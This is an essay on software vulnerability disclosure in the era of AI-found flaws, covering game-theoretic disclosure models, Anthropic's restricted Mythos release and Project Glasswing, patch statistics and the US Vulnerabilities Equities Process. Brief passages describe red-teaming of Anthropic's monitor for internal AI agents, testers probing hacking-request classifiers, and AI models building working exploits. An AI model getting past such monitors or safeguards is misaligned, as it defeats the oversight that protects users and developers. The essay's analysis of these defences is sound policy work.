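Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on a single system, the operating system OpenBSD, which they followed through fifteen versions and seven and a half years. Reports of flaws present from the start became less frequent, and the statistical evidence was strong. But the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years, so the supply was running down slowly. An analysis reported by Lemos in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* (2015) suggested that the best way to use up the easy flaws was to pay researchers to report them privately to the developer. This evidence answers Rescorla's doubt about finding flaws, but it supports private reports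 more than public ones.

Rescorla limited his argument to routine publication of familiar kinds of flaws, and he expected wider automatic patching to strengthen the case for disclosure. AI strengthens that case in two ways but may also weaken it. Similar models searching the same code raise p, and C_priv rises because a criminal who finds hundreds of flaws together can do far more damage in secret. But if models can turn a published description into an attack within hours, C_pub rises too.

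### A game with a hacker in it

Criminals in Rescorla's model make no choices and either find a flaw or don't. *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory* (Canann, 2019) includes a game in which the hacker does choose. The software maker either releases a patch for every flaw it finds or never releases one. Releasing a patch counts as disclosure because a hacker can take it apart to see what it repairs. Users then decide whether to install it, and those with little to lose don't. The hacker can attack the unpatched machines without spending anything, spend resources searching for a zero-day that works on every machine, or give up.

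Let f be the chance that a search succeeds when the maker discloses nothing. It falls to a lower figure, f′, after a patch, because there is one flaw fewer to find. Let u be the share of the network's value that sits on unpatched machines, and c the total cost of patching, as a share of what users would lose if the hacker broke into everything. When a search is worth the hacker's money before a patch but not after it, Canann's condition for disclosure comes down to

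u + c < f

The table gives users' expected loss under the model, as a share of everything at stake, when the maker has found a flaw. It uses Canann's example values of 50% for f and 33% for f′, with c set at 5% for illustration.

| Cost of searching for a zero-day | Nothing disclosed | Disclosed, 20% never patch | Disclosed, 60% never patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to be worth trying | 0% | 25% | 65% |
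| Worth paying only before a patch | 50% | 25% | 65% |
| Almost nothing | 50% | 33–38% | 65% |

In the top row, the hacker would have given up without the patch, which supplies the only means of attack. Disclosure is better in the lower rows if enough users patch. In the bottom row, the hacker often ignores the patch and looks for another zero-day, which patching doesn't protect against. The gain from disclosure then comes almost entirely from the drop from f to f′. If fixing one flaw did not make the next one harder to find, disclosure would be the worse choice in that row however many users patched. Rescorla could barely detect this depletion of flaws.

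In 2019 Canann thought the world was moving towards the top row. Symantec, a security company, had reported that zero-days were becoming more expensive to find, and that only 27% of the 140 attack groups it tracked had ever used one. Models like Mythos are reversing that trend by making zero-days cheaper to find. But while a laboratory still has its capability lead, most criminals must search without such a model, and the top row may describe them well. Publishing a flaw during those months could reveal one they would never have found. As the models spread, the lower rows describe criminals better.

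It is still unclear whether enough users install patches. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, which still infected over 300,000 systems in 150 countries. AI may help administrators install patches faster, but it also helps attackers study patches to learn about the flaws they fix.

The model also assumes that the warning comes with a patch. If the maker announces a flaw before the patch exists, u includes everyone except users who can disconnect or switch to something else, and disclosure almost always comes out worse. This is a serious problem for strict full disclosure, in which the finder publishes immediately whether or not the maker is ready.

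### Who goes looking

Park and Park's model, published in October 2026, gives a different reason for openness. It concerns how easily outsiders can inspect a system, rather than what to do with a flaw already found. The players are good hackers, who report the flaws they find, and bad hackers, who exploit or sell them. Each chooses one system to search, and the first to find a flaw in it wins a reward, which is generally larger for bad hackers. Hackers can examine an open system freely, but a closed one is harder or riskier to examine because its owner hides how it works or threatens to sue researchers.

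Suppose there are two equally skilled hackers, one open system and one closed system. Each hacker has a 30% chance of being bad. A flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 3 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 1. Each hacker wants to avoid competing with the other, who is less likely to choose the closed system. Avoiding competition this way is worth 2 to a bad hacker but only 0.6 to a good one, so only a bad hacker finds the closed system worth the cost. In equilibrium, every good hacker searches the open system and every bad one searches the closed system. The chance that a bad hacker finds a flaw is about 51% in the closed system and zero in the open system.

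Real behaviour would not separate so neatly, and Park and Park's general models allow for many hackers and many systems, with varying skills and motives. With enough hackers, and if very large rewards go mainly to bad ones, opening a system still makes a good hacker more likely, and a bad one less likely, to find its flaws first. The number of hackers need not be huge, since if five on average search a system, the chance that nobody does is under 1%.

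The result assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. Park and Park say that it does not automatically hold if everyone faces even a small cost, though they expect open systems to be safer in that case too. They also assume that a good hacker's report leads to a repair. Their model therefore supports letting outsiders examine systems and protecting them from lawsuits when they do. It gives much less support to publishing a flaw that nobody can fix.

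### What developers should reveal about unreleased models

The current demand for openness in AI is mostly about models that developers already use inside their own companies. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of what developers should report about models that do important internal work, such as AI research or producing training data. It covers what the models can do, how the company uses them, the safeguards on them, and who may use them for what. If a company will not answer everything, they would start with four questions:

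- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The second question comes closest to a public warning, since an answer would reveal a sudden jump in hacking ability before release. Anthropic disclosed such a jump with Mythos. Charnock and colleagues want a report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. California's law already requires companies to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter, but does not specify what they must reveal about the models.

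Their main reason is that governments and independent researchers can't prepare for abilities they don't know exist. Outsiders can find weaknesses that companies miss. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Published reports also give others a record to check later promises against, and companies may compete to look responsible.

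Charnock and colleagues concede that openness could reveal trade secrets to competitors and show attackers how to get past safeguards. They also note that rivals may speed up their own research if a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal work. They would therefore publish only general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Under this compromise, as under Project Zero's, the public learns that something exists but not how to use it. It weakens one of the original arguments for full disclosure, because somebody again decides who learns the important details.

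They also mention a problem that summaries don't solve. A company that must publish what it finds may avoid looking too closely. Outsiders also can't easily check a report without access to the models. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little reason to mislead, since a false report leaves a written record. That seems optimistic, because nobody can contradict a company that understates an ability until someone else tests the model. Inspection would help more, and METR has since tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment.

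### When nobody can defend themselves

The case for warning everyone is weakest when the people warned cannot protect themselves, because a warning can then help only by persuading people not to create the danger.

Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues attempted this in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), a warning by 38 scientists in the journal Science. The molecules of living things have a handedness, so natural proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect it. The scientists feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with no adequate way to stop the spread. They asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria and funders not to pay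 for the work.

They had good reasons to speak publicly despite the lack of a defence. They thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a large investment, so the warning gave a malicious reader little immediate help. It also reached the people whose work could create the danger. Some of them, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells.

A laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability only after training a model is in a much worse position. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can restrain the training of such models far more easily than their use. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it may take only a few. A leading model's files fit into about a terabyte, so copies are easy to hide. Once other states know that the model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted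 every copy, even if it has. A warning issued before training could support an agreement not to build the model. After training, an agreement would also require monitoring even small groups of chips, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

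## The case for telling defenders first

A warning issued before a patch exists reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, and the attackers can usually act on it sooner. Coordinated disclosure avoids this by giving the people who can repair the problem a private head start. An ordinary case, with a single flaw, runs like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes a report that lets the software's maker reproduce it.
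2. The finder sends the report privately to the maker. If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to make contact.
3. The finder sets a deadline, commonly 90 days away.
4. The maker writes a patch, tests it and releases it. A maker that is nearly finished can ask for more time.
5. The maker or the finder publishes an advisory, usually with a number from a public catalogue called CVE, and users install the patch.
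6. Some weeks later, when many users have updated, the finder publishes the technical details.

If the maker misses the deadline, the finder publishes anyway. Without that threat, a maker could ignore the report, but a deadline that is too early exposes users to attacks they can't stop.

### How long the maker should have

Arora, Telang and Xu worked out how to choose the deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). Their model has a "social planner", a body like CERT/CC that counts everybody's losses equally. The planner chooses T, the length of the *protected period* in which the finder keeps the flaw from the public. The maker sees T and then chooses τ, the day it will release a patch. The cost of the patch, C(τ), is lower when the maker takes longer.

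Users suffer losses while attackers know about the flaw and no patch exists. Let F(s) be the chance that attackers have found the flaw by themselves by day s, and D(x) the damage they do in x days. In simplified notation, when the patch comes after the deadline, the users' expected loss is

θ(τ, T) = ∫₀ᵀ D(τ − s) dF(s) + [1 − F(T)] D(τ − T)

The integral covers cases where attackers find the flaw on some day s before the deadline and use it until the patch arrives. The other term covers cases where they learn of it from the publication on day T. If the maker patches before the deadline, the integral stops at τ and the other term disappears.

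The maker bears only a fraction k of these losses, through lost customers and a damaged reputation, so it chooses τ to minimise

C(τ) + kθ(τ, T)

The planner chooses T to minimise the full cost,

C(τ) + θ(τ, T)

knowing how the maker will respond. Because k is usually less than 1, a maker with no deadline patches later than the planner would like. A shorter protected period makes delay more expensive for the maker and so speeds up the patch. But if the maker can't finish in time, attackers learn of the flaw while users have no defence. The best deadline therefore lies between immediate publication and no deadline at all.

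To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users lose an average of 0.1 a day while the flaw is secret, because attackers may have found it, and 1 a day once it is public. A patch that takes τ days costs the maker 360/τ, and the maker bears a quarter of the users' losses.

| Protected period | Patch arrives on day | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 9.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
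| 30 days | 38 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 20.4 |
| 60 days | 60 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 90 days | 90 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| No deadline | 120 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

With a 60-day deadline, the maker patches on day 60, since another day of work would save it 0.1 but expose it to 0.25 of its customers' losses. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that the patch and the deadline sometimes coincide. If attackers find flaws quickly enough to cause losses of 0.5 a day during the secret period, the best deadline falls to 38 days. If AI tools cut the cost of writing a patch to a quarter, it falls to 30 days.

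The threat of publication works less well on a maker that bears few of the losses. If k is 0.02 in the example, the maker takes 134 days to patch a published flaw, and any shorter deadline only exposes users. Volunteers maintain many of the world's most important programs as open-source projects, and they have no customers to lose. Offering these projects a draft patch probably does more good than setting a stricter deadline.

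The AI companies have not agreed on a disclosure deadline. OpenAI leaves its deadlines open-ended by default, which it calls developer-friendly. In the model, this resembles the bottom row of the table, where the maker takes longest. OpenAI's policy makes more sense if maintainers are already working as fast as they can, since a deadline can't speed them up. Anthropic kept the 90-day deadline for 2026 and will shorten it in 2027.

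Arora, Telang and Xu extended the model to users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. This gives the planner more leverage over the maker, so the optimal protected period is shorter. But the shorter period can raise total harm, because users who can't protect themselves face attacks sooner.

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concluded in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (2007) that the best disclosure policy depends on the risk before and after disclosure, what patching costs users, and the maker's own incentives. In their model, a well-chosen policy always gets a single maker to release a patch, though not necessarily by threatening publication, and sometimes the best policy sets no deadline. If several makers' products share the flaw, even the best policy can't guarantee that all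 of them will release a patch. When it does get a patch from each, the best deadline falls between the deadlines that would be best for each maker separately, so the slowest maker doesn't determine it.

One analysis found that an early-warning system that tells selected users about a flaw before a patch exists does not necessarily make society better off. The effect depends a great deal on who gets the warning, since a product's maker can protect all its customers, while a bank may protect only itself.

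### What Anthropic found and whom it told

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. The model's skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than from training specifically for hacking.

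One of the unknown flaws that the model found had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another had been for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

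Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, at its launch. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations joined in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

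The partners searched their own code and the open-source code they relied on. Anthropic separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure. Outside security firms reproduced the flaws, judged how serious they were and wrote them up for the maintainers, partly to protect maintainers from a flood of false reports. Some maintainers asked for the findings without this human check, and Anthropic sent those directly. The firms reviewed 198 of the early reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

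### Proving a discovery without revealing it

Coordinated disclosure makes it hard for the discoverer to convince others. Anthropic wanted to warn the public that a dangerous capability existed, but over 99% of the flaws it could have offered as proof were unpatched. It partly solved this problem with a *cryptographic commitment*.

A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. Anyone with the document can quickly calculate the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or find a second document that produces the same one. A researcher can therefore publish the string today and the document after the flaw is patched. Anyone can then recalculate the string to check that the researcher had that exact document on the earlier date. Carlini and colleagues published 15 such strings, for reports and working attacks that included a way past a smartphone's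 lock screen. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a commitment proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could be empty. Until Anthropic publishes the document, outsiders know only that it had a file of some kind. They must trust Anthropic about how serious the flaw is, and about the thousands of flaws it did not mention. The method proves a claim only once the document is published, but a government deciding in April whether to act needed the proof then.

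Anthropic later put its commitments in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each entry at first contains only a string and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the maintainer, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the string stays in the ledger, so Anthropic can't quietly remove a mistake. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated the string. Independent proof of a date requires a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

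A disclosure deadline gives software makers a reason to hurry only if they expect the finder to keep it. Nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch, the security company VulnCheck found ten entries in it that Anthropic had not disclosed by the 90-day deadline. By November, Anthropic had disclosed flaws in more than 40 projects, including Linux, OpenSSL and LibreOffice.

### How many flaws got fixed

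Finding flaws turned out to be much easier than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) published these totals for open-source software on its disclosure dashboard, covering Mythos Preview and the company's other models up to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
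| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly, so some of those are probably false alarms. Of the 6,009 findings that outside firms confirmed, Anthropic had reported only 1,862. Some of the rest duplicated other people's earlier reports, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. On 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to dashboard figures reproduced by the security project Openwall (2026). Even if all 629 patches in the November total had been for flaws reported by 22 May, three fifths of those flaws would have remained unpatched more than five months later. Anthropic may have missed some silent fixes, and maintainers may have decided that some flaws were not worth fixing, but most of these flaws had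 clearly remained unpatched beyond the 90 days that coordinated disclosure allows.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic, by withholding the details, was asking people to trust it. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), had already given some reasons for the slow patching. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Maintainers were also receiving a large number of poor reports that other people had produced with AI.

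The results were much better where the finder owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. In three weeks, business customers used a security tool running a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. A company can assign its own engineers to a repair, but an open-source project may have only a few volunteers. Telling defenders first helps most when they have engineers free to make repairs, so a laboratory that wants the same results elsewhere will probably have to pay for repairs as well as searches.

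### From restricted access to general release

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flagged one about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners, was the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic could thus sell most of the model's abilities while keeping the defenders' head start in hacking. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat the safeguards and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

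Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards against hacking. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

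Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a further step in August, which let security companies build the model into their products. Users of those products would receive a suggested patch or an alert but could not give the model instructions. In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access that security teams could apply for.

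### A game between laboratory, defender and attacker

How long should such a head start last? Landolt and colleagues tried to calculate it in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They treat the release of a model as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it. The laboratory moves first and has these options:

- public release, which gives the model to the defender and the attacker together
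- pre-release, which gives it to the defender at once and to the attacker after W weeks
- embargo, which keeps it from both of them

The defender then races to patch the same flaws that the attacker is trying to exploit. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues assume that 11% of machines get the patch each week, so full protection takes nine weeks. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to discover the flaw. Each player attempts one step a week, and a model's capability is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

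If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the average time for the whole sequence is the sum of the averages for each step. The calculation below applies this to a single flaw, using the success rates in the paper and assuming that shipping takes one week and no attacker learns from the patch.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the attack is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
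|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

The defender was ahead on average with GPT-4o. The attacker was slightly ahead by Opus 4.5, and with Mythos Preview the attack was ready three weeks before the patch. In the last row, only the defender has the new model, and the defender is ahead again. Users need time to install the patch, so the attacker can do some damage in every case.

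Landolt and colleagues solved the full game over 48 weeks. When both sides had the same model, attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, because faster defence roughly cancelled faster attack. One unit of welfare is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only the previous model, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. An embargo leaves both sides with the older model, so it does not create this gap.

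For Mythos Preview, the best pre-release lasted 24 weekly rounds and produced 3.48 more units of welfare than public release. The laboratory lost 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, so the net gain was about 2.3.

Landolt and colleagues then checked whether uncertain success rates would change the answer. For each of four successive releases, they drew 150 sets of plausible rates and solved the game again. Pre-release was the best choice in 80 to 95% of the draws, highest for Mythos Preview. These runs involved one flaw, and the median recommended delay for Mythos was 12 weeks. The 168-day figure comes from a case with two flaws, so doubling the number of flaws doubled the delay. They never solved the game with more than three flaws, while Anthropic's models have flagged almost 38,000.

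Landolt and colleagues estimated the success rates rather than measuring them, by having a language model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts who worked from published test results. The length of the best window depends on the cost of delay, which has no basis in data. They also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. They think this assumption makes defence look too strong but does not undermine the preference for pre-release. That seems right, since the preference depends on the difference between the two models.

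I question the game's single defender more. In the game, one player patches everything and tests a new patch within a few weeks. Anthropic's dashboard covers hundreds of separate projects, most of which had not finished after five months. The laboratory in the game also decides when the attacker gets the new capability. In reality, a competitor can give attackers that capability by releasing its own model, and several competitors had similar models by late August, before 168 days had passed.

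In the paper's results, changing the rates for writing and testing patches affected attacks and welfare most. This finding is probably more useful than the paper's estimate in weeks. It agrees with Anthropic's experience that human capacity to check and repair is the bottleneck. Giving defenders a better search tool helps less than a simple argument for a head start would suggest.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

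Coordinated disclosure has an obvious recipient when the discovery is a software flaw. But someone who discovers that an AI can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon, may not know who can defend against it. In a 2024 paper for IAPS, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a government coordinator to solve this problem.

The proposal includes both compulsory and voluntary reporting, since outside researchers may also discover a capability and have no legal duty to report it. The coordinator works as a clearing house and warns different defenders depending on the danger. For hacking, it might warn the makers of widely used software. For biological weapons, it might warn companies that sell synthetic DNA and can screen orders.

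Anthropic had suggested something narrower in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The American executive order of June 2026 then set up voluntary early government access to new models. Project Glasswing serves some of the same purposes for hacking.

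None of these is the clearing house that O'Brien and colleagues described. All of them are voluntary for developers, and the Forum's agreement covers only its members. Giving the government early access also does not ensure that warnings reach civilian defenders, since the NSA reportedly had Mythos Preview before CISA did. A coordinator would improve on this only if it had a duty to pass warnings on.

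### Who gets the head start

The objection that a private company decides who gets protected has some merit. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI also vets the users of its strongest security tools. Anthropic also sells access. Once their credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. A company in that position has some reason to exaggerate the danger to those without access.

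As long as a model can attack as easily as it defends, however, someone has to choose who gets it, because giving it to everyone who asks means giving it to criminals. Anthropic did not choose entirely alone, since the White House blocked one of its plans to admit more companies. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run this kind of work. The complaint is strongest when it is about procedure, because published criteria and a way to appeal would reduce favouritism without helping attackers. October's application tiers are a late step in that direction.

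Small users have a different complaint, because a rural hospital was never likely to meet Anthropic's test of importance. Arora, Telang and Xu's result about users who can't protect themselves applies to it directly. But the hospital could benefit without having the model. Most of its software flaws are in products that other organisations make, and when Mozilla repairs Firefox, the hospital gets the repair with its next update. Giving priority to software makers is therefore easier to defend than giving it to large users. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security. The hospital still has to install the updates, and nobody else will repair software that was written only for it.

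Secrets shared with hundreds of organisations also tend to leak. If, for illustration, each partner had a 0.1% chance a month of letting the model's abilities reach an attacker, the chance that at least one of 50 partners did so would be about 5% a month. With 200 partners, it would be about 18%. This is a reason to admit the makers of the most widely used software first, add others slowly, and keep the head start short, since the risk builds up every month.

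The harm from a leak also depends on what leaks. Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls or rents, so it can cut off a partner whose password has been stolen. It also keeps usage records for 30 days to look for abuse. The products it announced in August reduce the risk further, because a thief who breaks into one gets its alerts and patches but not unrestricted use of the model. A stolen list of unpatched flaws is worse than stolen access, because nobody can take it back. Partners first had to leave publication of flaws to Anthropic, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that it relaxed this rule about a month after the launch. Partners could then warn people outside the programme who might be running the same software.

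## The case for letting governments decide

A lab that tells defenders first also decides how much time they get to respond, with its own customers, competitors and revenue in mind. Some officials and scholars therefore want a government body to decide, after hearing from the agencies that break into networks and those that protect them. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, called weighing the risks and benefits of each flaw "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

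The break-even rule supports this up to a point, because a body that counts every loss discloses sooner than a laboratory that bears only half of them. But a government can gain far more from a secret flaw than a laboratory can, because it has spies who can use it. If a year's use is worth 3 to the government instead of 1, its threshold rises to 17.2% a year, above the laboratory's 11.7%, even if it counts every loss. The government would then keep some flaws that the laboratory would have disclosed.

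### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The best-documented attempt at such a body is the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* traces it to 2010, when the NSA began convening other agencies to discuss zero-days. The White House published the process's current charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry spread through a flaw the government had known about for years.

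The charter created an Equities Review Board with ten members: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, the Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA acts as the secretariat, which receives the submissions and keeps the records. A flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency submits a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
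2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Each agency has five business days to state whether it has an interest in the flaw and whether it agrees with the recommendation.
4. If agencies disagree, they have seven business days to settle the matter with the agency that submitted the flaw.
5. If they can't, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the case to the National Security Council.
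6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

A flaw that the agencies settle among themselves can therefore take 20 business days, or four weeks, to reach the maker.

Many of the charter's questions correspond to terms in the break-even rule. The board asks how likely attackers are to find the flaw (λ) and how much harm they could do with it (L). It asks whether enough people would install a patch to outweigh what attackers would learn from it, a question about E. It also asks how useful the flaw has been or could be for intelligence, military operations and criminal investigations (g), and whether the agencies have another way to get the same results. The remaining questions concern the damage to relations with companies and foreign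 governments if the public learned that the United States had known about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to the answers.

Some flaws do not go through the process because a sensitive operation or an agreement with a foreign government or private company, such as a non-disclosure agreement, restricts what the United States may reveal. The agency that holds such a flaw reports it to the board's chair instead, under rules in a classified annex. A contract also kept a flaw out of review in 2016, when the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. It explained that it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit.

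Beyond the NSA's figure of about 90%, the government has published very little about the results. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the government kept only a handful of new zero-days each year and held dozens in total, far fewer than many people assumed. The first official count appeared in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden released a document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to the document, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 had come before the board in earlier years.

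### Which way the process leans

Those who think the process leans towards disclosure can point to its rules. The charter states that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. Six of the ten seats belong to bodies whose main work isn't spying, war or criminal investigation, and together they could outvote the other four. The yearly review also favours disclosure, because an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to win the argument again each time. If each review has a 10% chance of ending in disclosure, a flaw has about a 59% chance of staying secret through five of them. The 10 older flaws in the 2023 count suggest that agencies do lose these reviews, or at least give up flaws they no longer need.

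Critics think the rules matter less than who controls the information. The agency with the most to lose from disclosure runs the secretariat and submits many of the flaws. It can show the other members exactly what intelligence a flaw has produced, but the Commerce Department can only guess how many companies would suffer if somebody else found it. No member represents foreign users. Third Way wants the board to give more room to civil liberties, including privacy, and to private companies' security and competitive interests. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) uses WannaCry and the NotPetya attack a month later to argue for closer outside scrutiny. Writing for the US Army War College, Gaudion adds that former officials, scholars and journalists have warned of loopholes since the process began.

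The published count can't settle this because it leaves out how many flaws the board considered. If the board kept four flaws in 2023, it disclosed 91% of those it considered, but if it kept 39, it disclosed half. Counts by severity would help even more than that total, since the worst flaws in the most popular software matter most to both sides.

The process also rests on presidential policy, which the next president can change without Congress. A 2017 bill to write the process into law, with the Secretary of Homeland Security as chair, never passed. The charter made the White House cybersecurity coordinator the director of the process, and the White House abolished that post six months later, though the charter lets an equivalent official take over.

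### Too many flaws for a committee

By September 2026, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) had argued that the coming mass of AI-discovered flaws demands changes to how the United States decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations. Healey and Daniel both knew that process well and thought it needed replacing. Michael Daniel had run it under President Obama. In July he was still cautious, telling CyberScoop that AI-driven attacks might turn out to be much like earlier attacks (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, 2026).

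In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls the SQL Slammer worm of January 2003, when the investment bank he advised cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched. In recent years, intruders who deceive employees have caused most of the trouble, but Healey thinks AI may soon make widespread flaws the main cause again. A government does the most harm by keeping flaws like these secret, since its own country's banks and hospitals have them too.

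The present procedure would cope badly with the number of flaws AI can find. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws found by Anthropic's models. If the NSA found as many with a similar model, and each of the board's ten members spent one hour on each flaw, the work would take about 60,000 hours, equal to 30 people working full time for a year. If the board kept a tenth of the flaws secret, it would also have 600 old cases to reconsider the following year.

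One answer is for an agency to send every flaw to the maker automatically, within days, unless it asks the board for an exception. The board could also limit how many exceptions exist at once. With a limit of 50, an agency that wanted to keep a new flaw would have to give up an old one, and it is better placed than a committee to judge which one it needs least. The limit would have to count flaws in common software more heavily, because 50 flaws in the world's most popular operating systems could do more harm than 500 in obscure products.

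### Gold Eagle

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 dealt with a different part of the problem, the software flaws that companies and researchers report. Section 2(d) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

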